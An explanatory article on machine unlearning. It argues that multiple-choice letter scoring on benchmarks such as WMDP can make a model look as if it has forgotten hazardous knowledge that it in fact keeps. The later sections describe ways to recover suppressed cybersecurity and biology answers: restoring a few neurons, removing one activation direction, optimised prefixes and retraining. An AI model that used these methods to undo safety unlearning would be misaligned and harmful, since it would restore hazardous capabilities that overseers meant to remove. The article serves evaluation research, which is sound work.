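# Unlearning that overfits the answer format of multiple-choice tests

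## What does a multiple-choice test of unlearning measure?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. Interest in it began with privacy, because laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people demand the deletion of their personal data, and a model trained on that data may keep reproducing it after it has been deleted from the database. Researchers also want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network from large language models, which learn by predicting huge quantities of text. Retraining a model without the unwanted text would solve the problem, but current models are so large that this is too expensive, so researchers adjust the trained model instead.

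The forget set is the material to be unlearned, and the retain set is the material whose knowledge should stay intact. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) call the model before unlearning the "base model" and the model after it the "unlearned model". Ideally, the unlearned model would behave like a model that had never seen the forget set. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) write this as a ratio. On any measure of performance, the unlearned model's average divided by the average of a model trained only on the retain set should be close to 1.

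Researchers don't have that comparison model, and wouldn't need unlearning if they did, but multiple-choice questions offer a substitute. Someone who knows nothing about a subject and guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, so Liu and colleagues suggest that the target for such tasks may be random guessing. If a model answers 64% of the forget-set questions correctly before unlearning and about 25% afterwards, while its score on unrelated questions hardly changes, researchers therefore read the result as success.

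A score of 25% only approximates what a model with no knowledge of the subject would get. Such a model can sometimes rule out an option because of its wording, which raises its score above 25%. A score far below 25% suggests that the model can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since it could hardly avoid the right ones so consistently otherwise.

### WMDP and TOFU

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 four-option questions written by experts: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. The questions avoid the most sensitive facts and cover related ones, such as the precursors or components of a dangerous procedure, so that the set could be public. They are used to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model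 has and to compare methods of removing it.

The standard test puts the same fixed text, called a template, around every question. The biology version opens with the line "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about biology." The question comes next, then four options labelled A to D, then the word "Answer:". The template includes no worked examples. MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, uses the same format and measures how much the unlearning has damaged general knowledge.

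Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, RMU, and reported these accuracies, in per cent, before and after they applied it:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

They describe the results for Zephyr and Yi as near random. That is a fair rough description, but on 1,273 questions the standard error of a pure guesser's score is only about 1.2 percentage points, so Zephyr's 31.2% is well above what luck would explain. The model may retain some knowledge, or the answer options may contain clues. In cybersecurity, the base models start at 44 to 52%, so their scores have much less room to fall than in biology. Accuracy on WMDP and MMLU is still a common way to report unlearning, and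 *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses it.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. No real text mentions these authors, so researchers have to teach a model about them before making it forget some of them. *ICCU* (2026) notes that WMDP, by contrast, tests knowledge that ordinary models already have.

### How three unlearning methods work

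Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. When the input is forget-set text, training pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a fixed random direction and makes them much larger, which leaves little usable information for the later layers. A second term in the training objective keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of the base model. Li and colleagues used running text for training, and no WMDP questions. The forget set was biology papers and passages from GitHub, and the retain set was Wikipedia text.

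Negative preference optimization (NPO) works on the model's outputs. It treats each answer in the forget set as a response the model should avoid, and lowers its probability relative to the probability the base model gave it. The training effect weakens as the answer becomes unlikely. Without this weakening, training against a text tends to ruin the whole model. NPO suits question-answer pairs such as TOFU's, but it can also run on other text. Feng and colleagues ran it on biology data in multiple-choice form.

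ELM (erasure of language memory) compares the base model's predictions after two prompts, one that presents the writer as an expert in the unwanted subject and one that presents the writer as a novice. Training then moves the unlearned model's predictions towards the novice's, with further loss terms that protect other knowledge and keep the writing fluent. Like RMU, ELM trains on running text.

If the unlearning data look like the test, a low score may mean only that the model now responds differently to that kind of prompt. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes experiments whose unlearning data contain all the facts on the test but deliberately avoid its multiple-choice format. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't address the method used to read off the model's answer.

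### Two ways to score one question

The usual WMDP score does not come from anything the model writes. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the test looks at four of them, the letters A, B, C and D, immediately after "Answer:". This is letter scoring:

answer = argmax over A, B, C, D of P(letter | prompt)

Here "argmax" means "whichever gives the highest value", and "prompt" means the whole template, including the options. Letter scoring always produces an answer. Even if a model puts 95% of its probability on a meaningless token and splits the rest among the four letters, the most probable letter still counts as its choice.

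When a model writes freely and the researcher then looks for a letter in its reply, some replies may contain no readable choice, and the researcher must decide how to score them. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) gives such replies 25%, the same as a guess. The paper attributes the low accuracy of some unlearned models to the format of their answers.

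Answer-text scoring leaves the letters out. The model sees the question without lettered options, and the researcher computes how probable it finds the text of each one as a continuation:

answer = argmax over options a of (1/|a|) log P(a | question)

Here |a| is the number of tokens in the option. Each additional token multiplies the option's probability by a number below one, so without the division by length, long options would nearly always score lower than short ones.

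An example with made-up probabilities shows how the two scores can differ. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget beekeeping and tests it with the question "What do beekeepers use to calm a hive?" The right answer is B, cool smoke. Each word counts as one token.

| Option | P(letter), base model | P(letter), unlearned model | P(option text), unlearned model | (1/\|a\|) log P, unlearned model |
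|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. vinegar | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| B. cool smoke | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 | −1.75 |
| C. salt water | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 | −2.56 |
| D. chalk | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −4.61 |

Before unlearning, the model easily picks B. Afterwards, letter scoring gives D, which is wrong, and ranks B last, but answer-text scoring gives "cool smoke" by a clear margin. A developer who saw only the letter-scoring column would conclude that the model had forgotten about smoke.

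The example also shows why answer-text scoring needs care. Without the division by length, vinegar would win with 0.04 against 0.03. But the division also introduces a bias, because it rewards phrases whose second word follows easily from the first, and "smoke" may follow easily from "cool" even if the model knows nothing about bees. One question on which the scores disagree therefore proves little, but consistent disagreement across hundreds of questions that the base model answered correctly is stronger evidence. Many of the public unlearned models examined by Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* do still favour the correct answer text, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026).

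### Format overfitting

Format overfitting is forgetting that appears in the question format used for testing but not when the same fact is asked for in another format. The name comes from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The comparison is a little loose, because RMU can produce format overfitting without ever training on a multiple-choice question. The term therefore describes only how the forgetting behaves, and there are at least three possible causes.

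One possibility is that unlearning suppresses the answer letters. The model still ranks "cool smoke" above the alternatives, but it no longer connects that answer to the letter B, or it now chooses the same letter for every question. A model that always answers D will score about 25% on any test that spreads its correct answers evenly over the four positions, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a model that lacks the knowledge.

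Another possibility is that something in the prompt disrupts the model's processing of whatever follows. The trigger may be the template, with its introductory line and its "Answer:", or it may be the topic. RMU is designed to cause something close to topic-triggered disruption, since it enlarges the activations on hazardous text until later layers cannot handle them. Li and colleagues took the unlearned Yi-34B, removed the answer options from one biology and one cybersecurity question, and searched for a string of tokens that would make the model answer. After 2,500 steps the model still produced gibberish, while the same search got an answer from the base model in under 50. Two prompts are a very small sample, but the result suggests that RMU's effect can extend beyond lettered questions. It also shows why topic-triggered disruption is hard to classify. If every question on the subject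 triggers it, the forgetting will look the same in all formats, and any remaining knowledge will show only in a format that disrupts the model less.

The remaining cause is the form of the training examples. A model that has learned to avoid certain answers to certain questions may have learned little more than that, and may still give the same fact when a user asks for it in a sentence with a blank. Feng and colleagues offer indirect evidence that form matters. They took one model that had unlearned biology from multiple-choice data through NPO and another that had unlearned it from running text through RMU, then retrained both on retain-set material in each form. The lost accuracy tended to return after fewer examples when the new data had the same form as the unlearning data. Because the two models differed in unlearning method as well as format, the comparison doesn't show how much of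 the difference in the original forgetting came from format alone.

### A low score and absent knowledge

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge will score near chance on questions about it, unless the options contain clues. But a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because the test only measures which of four letters the model ranks highest after a particular template, and a model can rank the wrong letter highest for reasons unrelated to the subject.

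Li and colleagues argue that models with a low WMDP score likely lack the knowledge needed for malicious use. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the paper and then head of Scale AI, told TIME that a sufficiently low score makes it "very likely" that a system is safe (*Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge*). This is reasonable for a model that nobody has tampered with. If it handles multiple-choice questions well in other subjects and fails in virology, the obvious explanation is that it doesn't know virology. Unlearning weakens this inference because someone has altered the model to lower its WMDP score. A good MMLU score is only partly reassuring. It shows that the model can still choose answer letters on harmless subjects, but unlearning may have damaged that ability only on hazardous ones.

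Li and colleagues acknowledge that question accuracy cannot establish whether knowledge has fully gone, and they ran further checks. On 122 private biology questions, the unlearned Zephyr scored about as it did on the public ones. This is good evidence that the effect extends to facts outside the public test, though the private questions used the same format and letter scoring. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct option from a model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that the knowledge was removed, or at least that a simple classifier cannot read the answer from the activations. But they concede that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. When they trained an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its accuracy came back.

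Deeb and Roger write that it has been unclear whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights or only makes it harder to access. Recovering the information through further training does not settle this either. Feng and colleagues warn that such training can teach a model the facts again, so a model retrained on the forget set could answer the questions even if unlearning had completely removed those facts.

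## How can a model lose the answer letter and keep the answer?

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to choose an option and then produce its letter. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, call this matching "symbol binding", a term they take from Robinson and Wingate. A language model has to learn this step, and can get it wrong even when it has chosen the right option.

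### From the question to the letter

A language model passes every token of the prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. At the last token, the model computes a score called a logit for every token that could come next, and converts these scores into probabilities. For the beekeeping question, the process is roughly this:

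1. The model reads the question and the options, and comes to favour "cool smoke".
2. Attention heads carry information about the favoured option to the last token of the prompt.
3. Other heads use that information to find the matching label, B, and copy it.
4. Later layers raise the logit of B until it is the most probable next token.

Most of the evidence for this comes from activation patching. Researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the position of the right answer, and copy some of the activations from the first run into the second. If the model then answers the second prompt with the first prompt's letter, the copied activations contained the information that determines the letter.

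In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied the order in which two fairly small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, pick an option and find its letter. They trained linear probes on school science questions, then shuffled the letters while leaving the options in place. At the line break after the last option, a probe could tell which position held the winning option, but not which letter it now had. Near the end of the prompt, the probes could read the letter but no longer the position. The models therefore seem to pick an option first and find its letter later.

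In patching experiments, Wong and colleagues copied the probe's signal at that early line break and the answer hardly changed, but doing the same at the last token had a large effect. A probe can read the early signal, but nobody has shown that the model uses it in that form. They also found a signal at the end of each option that transferred much better between options with the same letter than between options with the same text, which suggests that some letter information is present early.

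Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied the later steps in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit. They also found more preliminary evidence of "content gatherer" heads, which seem to pass information from the text of the right option to the correct letter heads. Together, 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct contributions to the right letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from a prompt with a different right answer, they recovered most of the model's accuracy on that other answer. But they used only six MMLU subjects that Chinchilla is good at, and their account of the correct letter heads only partly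 explained the heads' behavior when random letters replaced A to D.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similarly narrow mechanism in Olmo 7B Instruct. They took questions that the model answered correctly wherever the correct option was placed, and copied the last token's activations, one layer at a time, between versions with different correct letters. Layer 24 had the decisive effect, which came from a single attention head. Later layers then made the chosen letter more probable. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the model at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, and switched to the prompt's labels only at layer 29.

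A narrow mechanism may be easy to break. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite work by Li and Gao on GPT-2, an older model that strongly prefers the letter A. Li and Gao substantially reduced that preference by updating one vector in an MLP. If such a small edit can change which letters a model favours, unlearning could plausibly do the same by accident.

### Letter failures in ordinary models

Ordinary models that nobody has unlearned already fail at this step. Lieberum and colleagues scored three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU, by letter and by the text of the answer:

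| Model | Letter | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model appears slightly less ignorant when scored by the text of the answers than by their letters. The six-point difference is small, and some of it could come from clues in the wording of the options. A second test is more convincing because it requires no knowledge. The prompt names a word fragment, lists four fragments and asks which option matches. Only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models put their probability on the four letters, so they had picked up that a letter should come next, but they spread it evenly.

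Wiegreffe and colleagues used a similar task with questions about colours, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model they tested could name the colour when there were no lettered options, so any failure with the letters came from the format. During Olmo 7B's training, its accuracy on the lettered version rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, though the model still did poorly on harder tests. Before that rise, a letter-scored test would have revealed little about what the model had learned. In *Fine-Tune on the Format* (2025), Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin report that many small or partly trained models can select the right answer text but struggle to give its label. Training on a separate set of multiple-choice questions improved performance on all but one of their test datasets.

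Models that have learned the format can still prefer certain letters. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found such preferences across 20 models. On 1,000 MMLU questions with right answers spread evenly across the letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Its accuracy on MMLU was 53.1%, but it rose to 68.2% when the researchers moved every right answer to A and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D, even though the facts in the model stayed the same.

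To find out whether the letter or the position was responsible, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels, and separately removed them. For GPT-3.5-turbo, shuffling made little difference, while removal cut the measured bias on MMLU from 5.5 to 1.0 and left accuracy almost unchanged (67.2% against 66.7%). The preference was therefore mostly for the letter itself. This doesn't hold for every model, and in some a bias towards certain positions remained. They treat the observed letter probability as a product:

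P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option beside that letter)

If a model assigns "cool smoke" (B) five times the credibility of "chalk" (D), but its prior for the letter D is ten times its prior for B, it will answer D. The formula assumes that the two factors are independent, which is only an approximation, but it shows how a model can answer wrongly even when the credibility it assigns to each option hasn't changed.

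Letter scoring can also give a different answer from the one the same model writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable first letter with the option chosen in the written reply, which a trained classifier identified. The instructions were to reply with only a single letter. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the first letter and the written answer differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions, and accuracy was 41.0% by written answer and 34.9% by first letter. For Mixtral-8x7B, they differed on only 9.0%, and the accuracies were nearly equal.

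The written answer isn't always the better guide to knowledge. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written score collapsed while letter scoring still recorded choices. But the prompt can easily sway the letter. On opinion questions, when the prompt included a sample ending in "Answer: C", Llama2-70b-Chat's first-letter choice was C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

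### What training against a letter changes

Suppose a developer unlearns a fact by training the model to make the right letter less probable. Write z(k) for the logit of token k and y for the right letter. Then

log P(y) = z(y) − log Σ exp z(j)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The derivative of the second term with respect to z(k) is P(k), so

∂ log P(y) / ∂z(k) = 1 − P(y) if k is the right letter, and −P(k) otherwise.

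Training against the letter moves the logits in the opposite direction. The right letter's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to the probability that token already has. Here is the beekeeping question with four new invented logits, on the assumption that no other tokens exist and that each step changes the logits directly, with a step size of 1:

| Letter | Logit | P | Gradient | Logit after one step | Logit after two steps |
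|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. vinegar | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| B. cool smoke | 2.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 1.16 |
| C. salt water | 1.00 | 0.24 | −0.24 | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| D. chalk | −1.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

After two steps C has overtaken B, and letter scoring counts the question as forgotten. Nothing in the calculation involves smoke or bees.

Real training changes weights, and the gradient passes back through all the layers, including any that store the fact. So training against a letter may well damage the knowledge. The trouble is that it doesn't have to. A toy model makes this clearer. Let

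z(k) = g × s(k) + b(k)

where s(k) is how strongly the model favours the option beside letter k, g is the strength of the binding between options and letters, and b(k) is a standing preference for the letter, like the prior in Zheng and colleagues' formula. With g = 1 and b = 0, the s values are the logits in the table's first column of numbers.

If unlearning sets every s to zero, the preference for cool smoke is gone and each letter gets a probability of 0.25. If it sets g to zero instead, each letter also gets 0.25, but the preference for cool smoke is unchanged. The training objective has the same value in both cases, so it doesn't favour real forgetting. Training also changes both s and g from the start. The gradient for s(B) is 0.36, and the gradient for g is s(B) minus the probability-weighted average of all the s values, or about 0.51. These numbers depend on the toy model's setup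 and don't predict which part of a real network would change more.

The toy model also suggests that a score could fall far below 25% if training pushes g below zero, because the option the model favours most would then get the lowest letter score.

b can change even when the test has equal numbers of right answers at each letter. The gradient of the average log P(y) with respect to b(k) is the share of questions whose right letter is k minus the average probability the model gives to k. If these match for every letter, the gradient is zero at first. But the average log P(y) is concave in b, so this balanced point is a maximum, and training that lowers log P(y) will make any small imbalance grow. The model may end up choosing the same letter for every question.

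When the training answer is a letter, the argument also applies to NPO, which only rescales this gradient. If the training answer also includes the option's text, the gradient acts on those tokens too, and changing only the letter step won't be enough. Training on question-answer pairs may also suppress a particular sentence template, which is a separate problem.

The idea that unlearning breaks the binding step is still a hypothesis. The patching experiments described here all used ordinary models, and finding a letter mechanism in Olmo or Chinchilla doesn't show that NPO damages it. When Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models, accuracy returned to the base model's level under letter scoring but did not recover similarly under answer-text scoring. This gives the hypothesis some indirect support, because it is what one would expect if retraining mainly repaired the letter step. But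 the retraining data may also have suited lettered questions better, or answer-text accuracy may have had less room to recover. Shone and Dunlap's examination of individual neurons in public unlearned models bears on the hypothesis more directly.

### Methods that never see a letter

This derivation doesn't apply to RMU or ELM, because they train on running text. If their forgetting depends on the format, there must be another reason.

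One possible explanation is noise triggered by the topic. A multiple-choice virology item has hazardous terms in the question and usually in all four options, so after RMU the attention heads that find the favoured option and match it to a letter may receive corrupted input. Answer-text scoring doesn't need this matching. It only needs the model to give the right words a somewhat higher probability than the wrong ones, so a weak preference for the right answer might survive there after the letter has become random. This too is a hypothesis, and strong enough noise would probably ruin both kinds of scoring.

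*Leak@$k$* (2025) provides evidence that the disruption extends beyond letters. It added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP's biology questions and scored the models by the text of the options. The base model chose the new option 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. The NPO model also frequently wrote gibberish. These choices may not indicate ignorance, because the fifth option is an ordinary English sentence among technical phrases, and a model with disrupted predictions about biology might assign it the highest probability regardless of what the model retains. The figures also don't show whether the right option still ranks first among the original four.

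Wiegreffe and colleagues' colour task could help test the noise hypothesis. A researcher could replace the colours with virology terms, state the answer in the prompt and ask the unlearned model for the matching letter. This requires no knowledge of virology. If the model succeeded with colours but failed with virology terms, the cause would be trouble matching the answer to its letter, or reading the terms at all, rather than missing facts.

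## Does the correct answer return when letters are no longer scored?

The correct answer returns for many unlearned models. In November 2026, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap published a comparison on the company's Alignment Science blog. They tested 23 public unlearned models on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions, scoring the answer letters in one test and the answer text in the other. Some models came close to 25% under letter scoring. Under answer-text scoring, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions that the base model had answered correctly, according to Infobae and *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

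Several of the 14 models may share an unlearning method, so they can't be treated as 14 independent pieces of evidence. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

### How much does "most" prove?

A threshold of more than half is weaker than it sounds because of how the researchers pick the questions. A base model gets some answers right by luck, and the unlearned model can get them right by the same luck.

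Suppose a base model knows the answers to 300 of 1,000 questions. On the other 700 it has no idea, and ranks the options by irrelevant features, such as how common a phrase is. This puts the right option first a quarter of the time. Now suppose that unlearning removes all 300 facts but leaves the preferences among phrases as they were:

| | Questions | Right before unlearning | Of those, right afterwards |
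|---|---|---|---|
| Model knew the answer | 300 | 300 | 75 |
| Model did not know | 700 | 175 | 175 |
| Total | 1,000 | 475 | 250 |

The 175 lucky answers stay right because the model's preferences among the options haven't changed. On the 300 questions whose facts are gone, the model now chooses by those preferences and is right a quarter of the time, which adds 75. The unlearned model therefore ranks the correct answer first on 250 of the 475 questions the base model got right, or 53%, although it no longer knows any of the facts tested. The base model's score of 47.5% in this example is realistic, since Li and colleagues' base models scored 44 to 52% on the cybersecurity questions when scored by letter.

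Real unlearning probably disturbs the preferences among phrases too. If it scrambled them completely, the share would fall to 25%. So the share for a model with no knowledge left would be between 25% and 53% here, or higher if the wording of the options contains clues. The problem also shrinks if researchers pick the questions by the base model's letter answers, because luck with letters is then less closely related to luck with phrases. Still, a share just over half is weak evidence of surviving knowledge, while 80% would be hard to explain by luck. The count of 14 doesn't distinguish between these cases, so Shone and Dunlap's evidence from inside the models is important.

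### What the neurons do after unlearning

A neuron in one of a model's MLPs has a simple job. It computes a single number from the text so far, its activation, and uses that number to scale a fixed vector. The layer then adds all these scaled vectors to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer:

h_new = h + Σ a_i(x) × v_i

Here h is the residual stream at one token, x is the text so far, a_i(x) is the activation of neuron i, and v_i is that neuron's fixed vector. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of unlearned models with the same neurons in the base models to see how each group of methods lowers accuracy and whether the facts remain. One of these models has about 460,000 neurons.

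Shone and Dunlap found two main patterns. In the models that do best on the standard test, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times as strongly on cybersecurity text as they did before unlearning, but remain weak on other text, Infobae reports. Their output adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. An attacker usually plants a backdoor and uses a particular phrase as the trigger, but here the trigger is a whole subject and appears as a by-product of training.

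This fits *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), which described RMU as mostly flooding the residual stream with "junk" in hazardous contexts, making the model incoherent. A simple intervention to clear out the junk restored most of the coherence and a significant proportion of the hazardous knowledge. RMU may have removed the rest, or the clean-up may have been imperfect.

The standard test may favour methods that work this way. Developers train a model to forget the text in WMDP's forget set, but test it on questions that may concern other facts. A method that erased only the facts in the forget set would look like a failure, because the model could still answer many of these questions. A trigger that responds to cybersecurity in general would lower accuracy on all of them. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap say that a technique that truly erased the dangerous information might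 not do well on today's tests. They also doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that was not in the data it was told to forget. If they are right, choosing methods by their WMDP score will tend to favour those that disrupt the model's answers over those that remove knowledge.

The other pattern appears in four methods: gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR. Gradient ascent, the simplest form of unlearning, trains the model to make the forget-set text less probable. SimNPO simplifies NPO by dropping the comparison with the base model, and TAR aims to make unlearning survive later training. In these models, the answer seems to form in the middle layers and then be outweighed near the end. 凤凰网 reports that neurons already active on all kinds of text now fire 3 to 50 times as strongly, and up to hundreds of times as strongly in TAR. The damage therefore extends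 to ordinary text.

It isn't obvious why stronger neurons of this kind should make a model choose the wrong letter. One possible reason follows from the equation above. If a neuron near the end of the network fires about equally strongly on every prompt, it adds almost the same vector each time. The logit of token k then changes by roughly

b(k) = a × (w_k · v)

where a is the neuron's activation, v is its vector, and w_k is the vector from which the model computes the logit of token k. This depends on the letter but not on the question, so it is a standing preference for certain letters, like the b(k) in the toy model of letter scoring. If a becomes 50 times as large, so does b(k), and one letter may win on every question. The same addition would also favour certain words in the answer texts. But those words change from question to question, so it would act more like noise there, and a strong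 preference for the right answer could survive it. This explanation is speculative. Counting how often an unlearned model chooses each letter would be an easy way to test it.

The neurons only partly support the hypothesis that unlearning breaks symbol binding. If the model still settles on an option and fails afterwards, suppression should appear late. Olmo forms the letter in its later layers, so a disturbance there could easily affect it. But neurons that fire on all text are not specific to letters, and the damage they cause extends to ordinary text. The wrong letter may be just one symptom of a broader problem with producing output.

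### Undoing the disruption

The stronger evidence for surviving knowledge comes from experiments in which Shone and Dunlap restored neurons to their state before unlearning. In several models, they restored only a few dozen, roughly one in ten thousand. Some of the suppressed correct answers then returned to first place, ifeng.com reports. Restoring randomly chosen neurons instead had almost no effect, which rules out the possibility that any small step back towards the base model would work as well.

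One objection to this experiment is that the restored neurons come from the base model, which knows the answers, so restoring them may have put back some of the missing facts. The companion study on neurons makes this less likely. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, removing each one required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. If facts are usually spread this widely, a few dozen neurons could hardly contain all the answers that returned. But different facts can share neurons, so the argument isn't conclusive.

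Another experiment largely avoids the objection. When an unlearned model processes cybersecurity questions, the numbers that make up its internal signal shift in the same pattern, or direction, on every question. The researchers removed only this direction from models unlearned with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT. The share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction shared by every question can't contain the answers to hundreds of different ones, so the knowledge must have been elsewhere in the model, hidden by the shift. The new shares are also far above the 53% that luck could produce in the example with 1,000 questions.

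This result shows that a low answer-text score, like a low letter score, doesn't prove that knowledge was removed. The K-FADE and CUT models ranked the correct answer first on only 32 to 47% of questions before the repair, yet they still had most of the knowledge. The other nine of the 23 models are those that ranked the correct answer first on at most half of the known-before questions. If the percentages refer to the same set of questions, the K-FADE and CUT models are among these nine. Any of the nine that stay low after such repairs may have lost the facts, or may have a kind of disruption that the repairs don't undo.

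In the companion study, researchers interfered with the knowledge itself by removing neurons that help a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model named Jorge Luis Borges instead, another famous Latin American writer. As they removed more of these neurons, the probability of the right answer's first token gradually fell. If unlearning had removed the cybersecurity facts in this way, a plausible wrong answer should rank first under answer-text scoring. In most of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most questions.

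Removing facts so selectively is difficult because they share neurons with harmless knowledge. 凤凰网 describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, that fires on questions about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and also on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Both times, it pushes the model towards the word "John". Deleting that neuron to make the model worse at cracking passwords could also make it worse at answering questions about the New Testament.

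All 23 models in the study are public, and none is a commercial Anthropic system. Infobae reports that the researchers did not test whether the 14 models could give anyone practical help with a cyberattack. Inc. Russia notes that the results apply to the models and methods tested and don't prove that complete removal is impossible.

### When the letters recover and the text does not

Retraining an unlearned model is another way to look for hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that nobody could work out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, 凤凰网 reports. This suggests much of the knowledge was still there. But experiments by Feng and colleagues show the amount of recovery can depend heavily on how researchers score the answers.

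They used three tests: CHOOSE scores the answer letter, OPTION scores the answer text, and GENERATE has the model write its own answer. Retraining restored the letter score more fully than the answer-text score, especially for NPO. Letter scoring therefore makes forgetting look less complete than answer-text scoring does here, the opposite of the pattern in Shone and Dunlap's models.

Feng and colleagues found a similar gap when they put an optimised prefix, text meant to bring out the hidden answer, before the questions. The unlearned model then scored 53.9% when picking a letter but only 26.3% when writing out the answer. The letter score alone would make the knowledge seem easier to recover than the written answers suggest.

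A model that knew nothing would score close to zero on open-ended questions, because they have no options to guess among. Some of the 26.3% may therefore reflect real knowledge, even though the figure is close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. A base model also usually scores lower when it has to write an answer than when it can choose one, so the 26.3% should be compared with the base model's score in the same format. Without that score, we can't tell how much of the 27.6-point gap comes from unlearning and how much from the difficulty of the task.

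The two sets of findings may look contradictory, but a small extension of the toy model shows how both can occur. In that model, the score of a letter was g × s(k) + b(k), where s(k) is how strongly the model favours an option, g is the strength of the link between options and letters, and b(k) is a standing preference for a letter. Add a score for the answer text:

t(k) = s(k) + u(k)

Here u(k) is how natural the phrase sounds, regardless of whether it answers the question. For the beekeeping question, suppose the four options have s values of 0, 2, 1 and −1 in the base model, and u values of 0.5, 0, 0.6 and 0.2.

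Now take two unlearned models. In model 1, all the knowledge survives, but unlearning has cut g from 1 to 0.1 and left letter preferences of 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. In model 2, unlearning has reduced every s to a fifth of its old value, and retraining has since brought g back to 1 and b back to zero. The scores are:

| Option | Model 1, letter | Model 1, text | Model 2, letter | Model 2, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
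| A. vinegar | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| B. cool smoke | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C. salt water | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| D. chalk | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

Model 1 gets the letter wrong and the text right, like many of Shone and Dunlap's models. Model 2 does the reverse. It has lost four-fifths of its preference for cool smoke, but the remaining fifth is enough to select B because nothing else affects the letters. The scores for the answer texts also depend on how natural each phrase sounds, which outweighs the weak preference, so the model selects salt water. In free writing, cool smoke would be even harder to produce, because the alternatives would include every other phrase the model could write.

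Retraining might therefore restore the letter score completely while the knowledge stays badly weakened. The numbers are invented, and they don't show that this happened in Feng and colleagues' models. The letter scores there may have recovered for another reason, such as information supplied by the retraining itself. But the example does show that neither scoring rule is always more sensitive. A lettered question can detect weak knowledge that answer-text scoring misses, provided the letter step works, but if that step is broken, answer-text scoring can be the one that detects the knowledge.

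Differences in the models and subjects tested also matter. Shone and Dunlap tested public models on cybersecurity, while Feng and colleagues' NPO model had unlearned biology from multiple-choice data, so it was trained directly on the answer format used in the test.

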